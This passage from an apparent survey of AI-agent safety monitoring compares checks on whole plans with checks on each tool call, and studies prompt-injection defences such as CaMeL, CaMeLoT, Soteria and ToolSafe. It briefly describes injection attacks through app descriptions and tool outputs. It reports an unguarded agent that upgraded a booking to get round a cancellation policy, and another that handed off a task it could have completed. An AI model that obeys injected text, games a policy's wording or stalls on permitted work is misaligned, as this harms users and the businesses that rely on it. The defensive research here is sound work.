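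Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In communication tasks, the chance was 85.1% from "mild" and 96.9% from "elevated". These figures describe what the agent usually does. The assistant could still send a harmless message or stop, whereas the robot with 21% charge has no safe option left.

ProbGuard, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), applies a similar method to household robots and self-driving cars. One rule is that a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Developers choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another, then calculates the chance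 that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the robot or add a warning to the LLM's prompt.

In simulated household tasks, the threshold had a large effect:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
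| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made unsafe runs rare, but the robot finished few of its tasks. Warnings struck a better balance, reducing unsafe runs by about two thirds while preserving 80% of the completed tasks. However, the LLM could ignore a warning, so this version did not enforce the rule.

For cars, ProbGuard also covers rules that require a response by a deadline. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. A counter starts at 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each and resets if the car moves. If it runs out first, the car has broken the rule. ProbGuard combines the counter with its Markov chain to estimate the chance that the car will miss the deadline.

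In a driving simulator, ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time across seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.8 seconds. At 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe run.

The estimates are rough because Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculate that a formal guarantee on the accuracy of the household estimates would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

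### Is the answer a higher level?

In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents in complex systems often result from interactions among components that all meet their own requirements. Making each component more reliable does not prevent these accidents, because none of the components has failed. Leveson concludes that safety "must be controlled at the system level, not the component level" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014).

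Leveson's main example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, the movement produced false signals, which was normal for the legs. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as evidence of a landing. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

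A check on the lander's abstract plan would probably not have prevented the crash, because "extend the legs, descend, land, shut down the engines" is the right order and doesn't include false signals. A low-level check could have prevented it by ignoring landing signals while the spacecraft was still high above the ground. But someone had to consider the legs and the engine software together to see that this check was necessary. Leveson's system level therefore differs from the top of a plan hierarchy, since a system analysis covers more of the system's parts, while an abstract plan leaves out detail. Engineers may need the broad view to discover a rule that they then enforce on individual commands.

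The record rule is similar. In an example from Dhodapkar and Pishori, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent saves raw customer data in a working file and then includes it in an email. The abstract plan looks harmless, and the problem is visible only in the tool calls. A monitor that logs those calls can block the email without checking the higher-level plan. A monitor can also enforce the battery rule and avoid states with no safe continuation by checking individual actions, but it needs a running total for the first and a model of what each action does for the second.

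For rules about the past, a low-level monitor with a complete log can do anything a higher-level one can, as long as the log records which abstract steps the agent has completed. The log doesn't contain what the agent intends to do next, but an abstract plan contains some of that information. Schneider notes that information about future steps would make a monitor more powerful, though how much more was an open question.

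This matters most when one step undoes a condition that another needs. A monitor without access to the plan will let the robot start warming soup, and can only block it later at the kitchen door, with the hob still on. A plan check can move the soup step to a better time and confirm that the plan includes "switch off the hob", although only a monitor can confirm that the robot does it. Some software agent systems check the whole sequence of planned tool calls in this way before making the first one.

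Detecting a violation that involves several agents requires monitoring them together, but not necessarily at a more abstract level. Suppose one assistant saves a customer's record in a shared folder, and another mails the folder's contents to a supplier. If each assistant has its own monitor, the first monitor records no outside mail and the second records no access to a customer file. A single monitor for both assistants would catch the leak, and it could still check individual tool calls.

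Designers can also remove the interaction instead of monitoring it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recommend reducing the links between parts of a system, so that a change in one part is less likely to affect the others. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits hand-overs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. In the office, one assistant could read customer files without access to mail, and a second could send mail without access to the files. If the first can pass on only a complaint number and a choice of standard reply, the second never holds a record it could leak, and its monitor doesn't need memory. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that closely linked designs often allow a system to do more. Here, the assistants could no longer address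 the details of a complaint in their replies to customers.

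## When does the safety of an abstract plan carry over to its execution?

The abstract plan "carry the cup to the table" has many refinements, or detailed ways to execute it, and some may take the cup over a laptop. Even if a check proves that one refinement is safe, the robot may choose another. Approving the plan therefore protects the laptop only if the approval covers the refinement the robot uses.

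Planning researchers have studied when an abstract plan has a workable refinement, and control engineers have studied how far a robot can stray from its planned movement.

### Filling in the missing steps

Early hierarchical planners simplified a problem by ignoring some of the conditions on its actions, solved the simpler problem, then added steps to meet the ignored conditions. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) said a hierarchy has this property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can complete every abstract solution into a detailed one. The planner then never has to go back and choose a different abstract plan.

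Few real problems have this property. Bacchus and Yang, in the later paper *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call it a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, agrees that designers can rarely guarantee it. The property can fail because the ignored conditions may depend on one another, or on facts that the abstract plan has already fixed.

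An example from Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, works as a puzzle with three switches:

- Switch A moves only when exactly one of B and C is on.
- Switch B moves only when A and C are in the same position.
- Switch C moves only when A or B is on.

All three switches start off, and the goal is to have only C on. A planner that ignores switch A, and every condition that mentions it, gets the one-step abstract plan "turn on C". Adding moves of switch A cannot make this plan work, because C cannot be switched until A or B is on, A cannot be switched while B and C are both off, and the plan never touches B. The full puzzle can still be solved by turning on B, A and C in that order, then turning off B and A.

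If the planner finds a dead end like this before the robot moves, it loses only time. A robot that works out the details of each step as it reaches it may already be holding a full kettle when it finds the dead end.

*Automatically generating abstractions for planning* (Knoblock, 1994) used a different property, ordered monotonicity. It guarantees that refining an abstract plan does not change the plan's structure, because the added steps do not change the facts in the abstract plan. As Helmert explains, an abstraction has this property if changing an ignored fact never depends, even indirectly, on a fact that the abstraction keeps. In a delivery problem, for example, the abstract plan might cover only the loading and unloading of parcels. A van can drive anywhere regardless of where the parcels are, so the planner can add the drives without changing the rest of the plan.

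Ordered monotonicity is useful for rules about order, though it does not guarantee that a plan can be completed. Suppose the kitchen robot's abstract plan tracks the hob and the room the robot is in, and refinement adds only arm movements within a room. These movements can't relight the hob or take the robot out of the kitchen, so if the abstract plan satisfies the hob rule, every such refinement does too. The spill rule can't be checked on this plan, because the plan doesn't track the cup's path.

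### What a sound abstraction guarantees

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) connects the two levels more precisely, using the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A refinement mapping assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level condition to each high-level fact. In the paper's example of a shipment to a café, "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature", and the fact "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed". "Take route A" becomes "take any open road to a certain junction, then any open road from there to the end of the route".

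The high-level description is a sound abstraction if every situation that the low-level description allows has a high-level match. In matching situations, the two levels agree on every high-level fact. A high-level action is possible exactly when its low-level program can run to completion, and the resulting situations also match.

Suppose α is a high-level plan and φ is a condition stated in high-level terms. Banihashemi and colleagues proved that if the high-level description implies that α is possible and makes φ true, then some refinement of α is possible and makes m(φ) true. They also proved that the refinements of α can't disagree about the result:

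if m(φ) holds after one completed refinement of α, it holds after all of them

This result is not enough for a plan check, because φ can mention only high-level facts and the result applies only at the end of a high-level step. Every refinement of "carry the cup to the table" ends with the cup on the table, but the cup may pass over the laptop on the way. Adding the fact "the cup is above the laptop" to the high-level description would not help, because that fact is false both before and after the step.

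A fact that records history, such as "the cup has been above the laptop", would still be true at the end. But some refinements would make it true and others would not, so the description would no longer be a sound abstraction. The designer can fix this by enforcing the spill rule inside the skill, narrowing the program behind "carry the cup" to paths that avoid the laptop. All refinements then have the same effect on this fact, so a check on the plan is reliable.

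Software can sometimes prove that an abstraction is sound. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) gives one formula for "some execution of this program makes φ true" and another for "every execution does". Where a program can choose between two branches, the first formula joins them with "or" and the second with "and". The paper's system verified the abstractions in all seven test domains within seconds. The logic describes discrete steps, such as lifting one block off another, but cannot represent the block's path through the air.

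### One safe refinement or all of them

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe gave abstract actions an "angelic semantics", which describes a high-level plan by the set of states the agent could reach through some refinement of it. The plan counts as a solution if this set contains a goal state, because the agent will choose the refinement and can choose one that reaches the goal. A demonic semantics assumes that an adversary chooses the refinement, so every refinement has to succeed.

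The same distinction applies to safety if the sets contain whole traces instead of final states. Let R(p) be the set of traces that the refinements of plan p could produce, and let S be the set of traces that obey the rule. Then:

- Some refinement is safe if R(p) ∩ S is not empty.
- Every refinement is safe if R(p) ⊆ S.

Suppose the robot has three ways to carry the cup:

| Path of the cup | Ends on the table? | Obeys the spill rule? |
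|---|---|---|
| Straight across, over the laptop | Yes | No |
| Around the front of the laptop | Yes | Yes |
| Around the back of the laptop | Yes | Yes |

The plan passes the angelic test for the spill rule but fails the demonic one. Passing the angelic test is enough only if the component that picks the path also applies the rule. A motion planner that looks only for the shortest path would send the cup over the laptop.

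The set R(p) is usually too large to list, so planners approximate it from both sides. A lower approximation, R⁻, contains only outcomes the robot can definitely achieve, and an upper approximation, R⁺, contains every outcome that might be possible. A checker needs a safe trace in R⁻ to prove that a safe refinement exists, and it needs R⁺ ⊆ S to prove that every refinement is safe. If R⁻ contains only the path around the front, the checker can prove that the robot can deliver the cup safely, but R⁻ gives no information about the straight path.

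A robot chooses its path but can't control whether it slips or a draught pushes it. A useful guarantee therefore has to ensure that the robot has some choice that stays safe whatever its surroundings do. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends sound abstraction to agents in this position. Under certain conditions, if the agent has a high-level strategy that succeeds however its environment responds, it also has a low-level strategy that refines the high-level one and succeeds. The agent still has to find and follow that low-level strategy.

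### Testing one refinement in a simulator

A robot does not need every refinement of an abstract plan to be safe if it finds one safe refinement in advance and executes exactly that one. *Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar et al., 2024) presents a system for robot arms that works this way. An LLM writes a short program that fixes the sequence of skills but leaves some numbers open, such as how far from the centre of a bowl to release a block. It also gives a range for each number. The system samples values from these ranges, runs each resulting plan in a physics simulator, and tests whether the arm can reach every position, avoid collisions, hold objects securely and put them down stably.

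The LLM does not receive these constraints. If no sample passes, the system reports the two most common violations and the steps where they occurred, and the LLM writes a new program. The sampling budget was 10,000 for drawing tasks and 1,000 for the others.

In one task, the arm had to put a green block in a bowl, but an orange block was on top of it. The LLM's first program told the arm to pick up the green block and place it in the bowl. With every set of numbers sampled for the program, the arm hit the orange block at the first step. No other choice of numbers could have prevented this, so the plan had no safe refinement. After the feedback, the LLM added steps to move the orange block out of the way.

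Curtis and colleagues ran ten simulated tasks ten times each, with GPT-4 as the LLM. PRoC3S succeeded in 73% of the trials, compared with 46% without feedback. A rival method, in which the LLM used feedback but chose all the numbers itself, succeeded in 32%. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the differences may now be smaller.

The trials on a real arm are more informative about whether a plan's safety carries over. In 19 of 20 trials, PRoC3S found a plan that passed the simulator, and 14 of these plans worked. In three of the other five, the arm failed to grasp an object, and in two there was a collision, once between parts of the arm itself. About a quarter of the approved plans therefore failed on the real robot, although 19 is a small sample and the arm had no chance to replan after a mistake. The errors came from differences between the simulator and the real world, so a better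 LLM would not have prevented them.

Curtis and colleagues state that their framework does not guarantee sound plans, so an outside researcher quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely* overstated the result in crediting the method with ensuring "verifiably safe and correct actions". The paper's formal definition applies constraints to the state after each skill, when the cup is already on the table, so designers would also have to test the cup's whole path to enforce the spill rule with this framework.

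### Keeping a margin for tracking error

Control engineers try to account for every movement a robot might make while following its plan. Their planner uses a simple model of the robot, such as a point that can move in any direction. The real robot has momentum and sometimes slips, so a tracking controller keeps it as close to the planned path as it can. The tracking error bound is the farthest the robot can stray from that path under stated conditions. If the planned path stays at least this far from every obstacle, after allowing for the robot's size, the robot can't hit anything while those conditions hold.

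Take a robot 0.6 m wide that has to pass through a gap of 0.9 m. If it can stray by ε on each side, it fits when:

0.6 + 2ε ≤ 0.9

| Mode | Error on each side | Width needed | Fits through 0.9 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | Yes |
| Fast | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | No |

The planner must therefore choose the slow mode or another route. If it had a single bound for all speeds, it would have to use 0.2 m and reject the gap even when the robot was moving slowly. The robot also has to slow down early enough, because the slow mode's bound does not yet apply if the robot is still 0.18 m off its path when it reaches the gap.

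Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems*, turned this choice of modes into a contract between planner and controller. Each mode has limits on the vehicle's speed and commands, and a range of disturbances that could occur within those limits. If the vehicle stays within the limits and the disturbances stay within the range, the controller guarantees a bound on the tracking error. The planner picks a path and a mode together, and enlarges the obstacles by that mode's error bound.

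In their simulation of a quadcopter, the planner worked in steps of 0.5 seconds and the controller in steps of 0.05 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the quadcopter can travel 0.75 m between two planning points, so both points could be clear while the path between them went through an obstacle. This is the same problem as the cup that crosses the laptop in the middle of a step. To prevent this, the planner also checks the nine controller steps in between.

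Kögel and colleagues proved that if the planner can find a first plan, the planner and controller will always have a valid solution afterwards, and the vehicle will avoid every obstacle. The proof requires each plan to end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as hovering in place. If the planner later finds nothing better, the vehicle can follow the rest of the old plan and remain in that final state.

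With only one mode, a quadcopter's planner found no way around an obstacle when it planned 15 steps ahead. Planning 30 steps ahead worked, but took up to 60 seconds to compute, far too slow for a planner that must update every half second. With a fast mode of up to 1.5 m/s and a slow mode of up to 1 m/s, the quadcopter reached its goal by a direct route.

That work assumed linear equations of motion, for which engineers can calculate the error sets directly. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to find a controller and its error bound for more complicated vehicles. They define a bound as a set that the vehicle's error never leaves, under any command the planner may issue and any disturbance in a stated range.

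One network learns the controller, and the other learns a function V of the tracking error e. The training aims for a V that decreases wherever V(e) ≥ 1. If this succeeds, the error can't leave the region where V(e) ≤ 1, for much the same reason that a robot with a control barrier function can't leave its safe set. The planner uses an ellipsoid around this region as its margin, and the training makes the ellipsoid as small as possible.

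Good results on training samples don't prove that the conditions hold everywhere, so a solver searches for counterexamples. Each counterexample is an error, a planner command and a disturbance that together break one of the conditions. The method adds any counterexamples to the training data and retrains, repeating until the solver finds none.

Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a quadcopter and two models of road vehicles. The quadcopter's full model had ten state variables, while its planner used only the three coordinates of its position. With obstacles enlarged by the learned bound, the quadcopter avoided them all, and its tracking error stayed within the bound. The team has not yet tried the method on a real robot.

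The certification is also limited because the solver searches only a chosen range of values and works with finite numerical precision. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns its latest controller and bound even if the solver is still finding counterexamples, so anyone who uses the result has to check how training ended.

### What breaks the link

A tracking error bound holds only for the disturbances its designers included. The quadcopter bound allows for wind that pushes the vehicle at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis. A stronger gust voids the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a collision. When Kögel and colleagues simulated strong wind that their controller did not explicitly take into account, their quadcopter still reached its goal without hitting anything. This shows only that the margins were larger than necessary in that run.

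A robot can detect some of these failures by comparing its position with its plan. If the robot approaching the gap is 0.12 m off its path after settling into the slow mode, at least one assumption behind the 0.1 m bound is false. The robot should then stop or replan while it still has room.

A contract can also be based on a model that doesn't match the real machine. Li and colleagues model one of their test road vehicles with a mass of 1,670 kg and fixed tyre properties. A heavy load or worn tyres could increase the real tracking error beyond the bound, unless the designers had included these changes in the range of disturbances. The solver can't find this mistake, because it searches for counterexamples in the same model. The sub-plan contracts that some developers write for tool-using agents have a similar weakness if a tool doesn't behave as described.

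Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, warn that a planner's strong safety assurances may mean little in practice if its model does not match the real system. They also describe a "diffusion of responsibilities", in which the planner and the controller are each designed to rely on the other to keep the robot safe. The contract by Kögel and colleagues avoids this confusion by making the planner responsible for obstacles and the controller for accuracy. But under this division, if a chair is missing from the planner's map, the controller has no information about it and will follow the planned path straight into it.

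Finally, margins can become so wide that the planner rejects every plan. Suppose the robot's map may misplace each side of the gap by up to 0.06 m. With the tracking error of 0.1 m, the robot now needs 0.6 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.92 m, so the planner rejects the gap even in the slow mode. The robot might well have fitted through, since the worst errors rarely occur together, but the planner can't prove that it will. If every other route has a similar gap, the robot stays where it is.

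A more accurate map or an even slower mode could make the gap usable again. Engineers could also lower the tracking error bound in the planner's settings to 0.08 m, which would reduce the width needed to 0.88 m. The planner would then approve the path, but the guarantee would hold only if the controller could keep the robot within 0.08 m of it.

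## For agents that call software tools, is it better to check the plan or each call?

A software agent can often write its plan as a short program before acting. Developers can then check the program, check each tool call as the agent makes it, or do both. In the most complete experiment so far, violations fell to zero only when a monitor checked every call. The plan's contribution is harder to measure, but a plan can include steps that a rule will require later and give the agent another way forward when the monitor blocks a call.

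### Planning before reading untrusted text

Two of the main plan-first designs are defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. Most agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one, so an instruction hidden in one result can change every later step. If the agent completes its plan before reading anything from outside, the hidden instruction cannot change the plan.

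*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to assistants that use third-party apps. An app's description can be as dangerous as its output. In one attack on an earlier system, a user asked for the fare between two streets, which two ride apps could provide. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app, and the planner followed it.

ACE's planner therefore receives only the user's request. It has no list of installed apps, so it invents the ones it needs. For "load file.txt and summarize it", it writes an abstract plan with two imaginary apps, DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer, and specifies the inputs and output of each. ACE then replaces each imaginary app with a real one. A second LLM compares each imaginary app with each installed app separately, so one app's description cannot make the LLM reject another app. If several combinations of apps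 would work, ACE prefers those that need fewer permissions.

ACE then checks how data would move through the finished plan. If the plan loads bank details, which the user has labelled "financial", and passes them to a mail app cleared only for "personal" data, ACE rejects it before any app runs. Each app runs in its own container. ACE treats the app's output only as a value of the expected type, such as a number or a string, and no LLM reads that output to decide what to do next.

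Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 cases in which one app's output tried to make the agent call a malicious app. None of the attacks succeeded with any model they tried. The best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. Most of the failed tasks failed because ACE did not match an imaginary app with the right real one. Current models would probably do better.

The security result is narrow because an attack counted as successful only if the malicious app ran. A ride app that the user chose to install can still report a false fare. The data check also depends on the user's labels, so ACE will not detect a leak of bank details that the user has not labelled.

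Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, lets the plan make more use of untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs. A privileged LLM receives the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns specific information, such as a client's name. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. An attacker who tricks the quarantined LLM can't add a call to the plan, but can make that LLM return the wrong address, and the plan would then send a message there.

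CaMeL deals with this problem at each call. Its interpreter tags every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. Before each call, a short policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The tags give the check information from earlier steps that the text of the call lacks. One policy requires a new password to come from the user. In the office, a customer's record could carry a tag that lets only staff read it, so a call that mails the record to a supplier would fail.

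However, CaMeL's checks come late. Suppose a security agent needs approval before it cuts an infected computer off from the network. If the plan has no approval step, a call-level policy can deny that action only after a long investigation that the user has already paid for. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket", because no single call breaks it.

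### Checking the code before it runs

CaMeLoT, released in September 2026, checks CaMeL's plans before they run. It converts each plan's Python code into a finite-state machine with a state for each step. Each state records which tool the step calls, which tools the agent has already called, and whether the arguments come from a trusted source. A model checker, nuXmv, then tests every path through the machine against the rules. The rules use CTL, a temporal logic in which AG means "at every step on every path" and AF means "eventually on every path".

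Here is a short plan for telling Bob about a meeting:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Ask the quarantined LLM to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

One rule says that the recipient of a direct message must always come from a trusted source:

AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)

CaMeLoT follows the origin of each value through the plan:

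| State | New value | Origin | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Holds |
| Read messages | Channel messages | Outside source | Holds |
| Find address | Bob's address | Quarantined LLM | Holds |
| Send message | Recipient, copied from Bob's address | Quarantined LLM | Broken |

The check fails before the agent has read or sent anything. nuXmv returns the path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged LLM and prompts it for a new plan. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the planner could have written it into the code as a fixed value. That plan would pass because CaMeLoT treats fixed values as trusted.

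CaMeLoT's state machine lets the agent leave a loop or repeat it at any point, regardless of the code, because CaMeLoT does not work out how many times the loop will run. The machine stays finite and includes every real execution, so it is an upper approximation, like the set R⁺ for a robot's refinements. A plan may fail the check because of a path that can never happen.

Suppose the security agent's plan loops over a fixed list of two managers, asks each for approval, and then isolates the computer. The rule forbids isolation before someone has been asked. The real plan always asks both managers, but the state machine also contains a path that leaves the loop without asking anyone, because some loops run over empty lists. nuXmv finds this path and rejects the plan, even though the plan is safe.

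Conditions cause the same problem. A plan may ask for approval if an alert is serious and later isolate the computer if the alert is serious. CaMeLoT ignores the condition in both places, so its machine includes a path that skips approval and still isolates the computer. The planner could repair this plan by putting both steps under one condition.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for a standard set of tasks. Others depend on facts available only at run time. They also ran both systems on 97 ordinary tasks, such as sending messages and booking travel, with plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 and blocking 17. CaMeL alone blocked nine, mostly because of run-time facts such as who could read a file,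 and CaMeLoT alone blocked seven.

These tasks contained no attacks, so each system stopped about a quarter of the harmless work. CaMeLoT might have completed some of the stopped tasks by repairing their plans, but the team had turned off repairs for rule violations.

The plan check was more useful for rules about order and follow-up. The team wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent, including one that never closed its incident ticket and one that isolated a computer before confirming it was the right one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what a plan check can add but not how often agents make these mistakes.

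CaMeLoT can also turn the user's request into rules for checking that the plan does what the user asked. An LLM chooses from a fixed list of rule types, and ordinary code writes the formula. This method identified exactly the right actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. When four LLMs wrote the formulas directly, the number of tasks with only valid formulas ranged from 12 to 96, depending on the model.

### A verified plan and a monitor on every call

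*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) combines checks on the plan with checks on each call, using two kinds of rule. A tool contract states what a tool requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. A policy rule covers the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the customer has not flown any part of it. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so the agent can't make it up.

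Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which each state is a stage of the task, each transition makes at most one call, and a guard is a condition that decides which transition the agent may take. A first attempt at a cancellation plan might be:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
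| Decide | None | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise refuse |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

Before the agent makes any call, an automated verifier called Dafny works out what must be true at each state and checks three things. Every call must satisfy the tool's contract. The plan must never get stuck, and it cannot at "Decide" because the two guards cover every possible number of hours. Every path to an end state must satisfy the policy rules. This plan fails the last check because it can cancel a reservation without checking whether the customer has flown. Soteria reports the problem to the planner, which has up to eight retries. If no plan passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that were not verified.

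The verifier accounts for the guards, so it can rule out many of the impossible paths that CaMeLoT would include. It avoids the loop problem by rejecting any plan whose graph contains a cycle.

Common procedures, such as cancelling a reservation or issuing a refund, become sub-plans with their own contracts. They are the software counterpart of a robot's skills. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once, then uses only its contract when checking a larger plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans cut the median plan from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed verification rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. However, the verifier can check a rule that connects calls in different sub-plans only if the contracts mention the relevant facts.

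At run time, a monitor adds each proposed call to the log of earlier calls and checks whether the extended log would break a rule. If it would, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason, and the agent can consult the rest of the plan for another step. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rules. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan, but it can block harmless ones. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, the strict mode may block the lookup because the cancellation plan doesn't include it.

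He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 long tasks involving files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails. This table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, with the best of the four alternatives in each case:

| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best alternative | Shop: Soteria | Files: best alternative | Files: Soteria |
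|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

Soteria had no violations with any model. However, the test counted violations of the same 98 rules that the monitor enforces, so the result shows that the monitor works but not that the rules are sufficient. The tests of SafetyDrift have the same weakness. Soteria's team also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

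A rule can allow actions that the policy behind it forbids. In one of the airline runs, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class because business-class reservations qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy does not permit this. But Soteria's eligibility formula accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it would satisfy the formula.

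Soteria's higher success rates also depend partly on counting a run as a success only if it had no violations. On the file tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% with no guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. In more than half of the tasks it completed without a guardrail, the model broke a rule, such as the requirement to read a file back after writing it. Whether Soteria's result is better depends on how much those rules matter.

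### What did the plan contribute?

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor on each call added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

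Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. Some plans never passed verification, and nothing made the agent follow the ones that passed. Because agents can depart from their plans, verifying a plan protects the customer only if something also controls the tool calls.

The monitor produced the largest improvement in both safety and success, but the experiment didn't test it without a plan, so its effect alone is unknown. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, a guardrail that checks each call against rules without a plan. With the team's rules translated into its format, AgentSpec had 8 violations and a 50% success rate with GPT-5.4-mini, and 14 violations and a 36% success rate with Gemini 3 Flash. AgentSpec is an imperfect substitute because a monitor that enforced every rule would have had fewer violations.

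The advantage of checking the plan looks smaller in repeated runs for at least one model. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in these runs, instead of eight.

A plan can still do two things that a blocking monitor can't. One is to include required follow-ups. A monitor can block a write to a file until the agent has read the file, but it can't make the agent read the file again afterwards. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes this second read, and checks for unfinished duties when the task ends. This makes the follow-up more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent can depart from the plan.

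A plan can also help an agent that is stuck or overcautious. In one shop task, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails made 11 calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then passed the customer to a human without making the exchange. Without guardrails, it made the expected change in 57% of the shop tasks that required a change to the database. With Soteria, it did so in all of them, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

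### Checking calls without a full plan

A guardrail that explains its decisions can also help an agent recover, even without a full plan to check. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to evaluate each proposed call using the user's request and the earlier steps. The model assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows an injected instruction, and how dangerous the call is. If it finds a problem, the agent receives its analysis and can choose a different call.

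With GPT-4o as the agent, this guard cut the success rate of injection attacks on one benchmark from 56% to 1%. Completion of the users' own tasks rose from 27% to 43%, because the agent was no longer following the attacker's instructions. When the guard ended the task after finding a problem, instead of sending feedback to the agent, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but task completion was only 21%. In a test with a smaller agent, 26% of attacks succeeded when the guard sent only its danger rating, compared with 7% when it sent its full analysis.

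A later test was less favourable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, compared ToolSafe with their own guard, TRIAD. TRIAD also examines one proposed step at a time, but it tells the agent to proceed, to refuse, or to revise the step and keep the harmless part of the task. This table shows the results when attackers hid instructions in tool outputs:

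| Agent | No guard: attacks succeeded | No guard: tasks completed | ToolSafe: attacks succeeded | ToolSafe: tasks completed | TRIAD: attacks succeeded | TRIAD: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 6% | 62% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60% | 58% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 36% | 5% | 10% | 6% | 81% |

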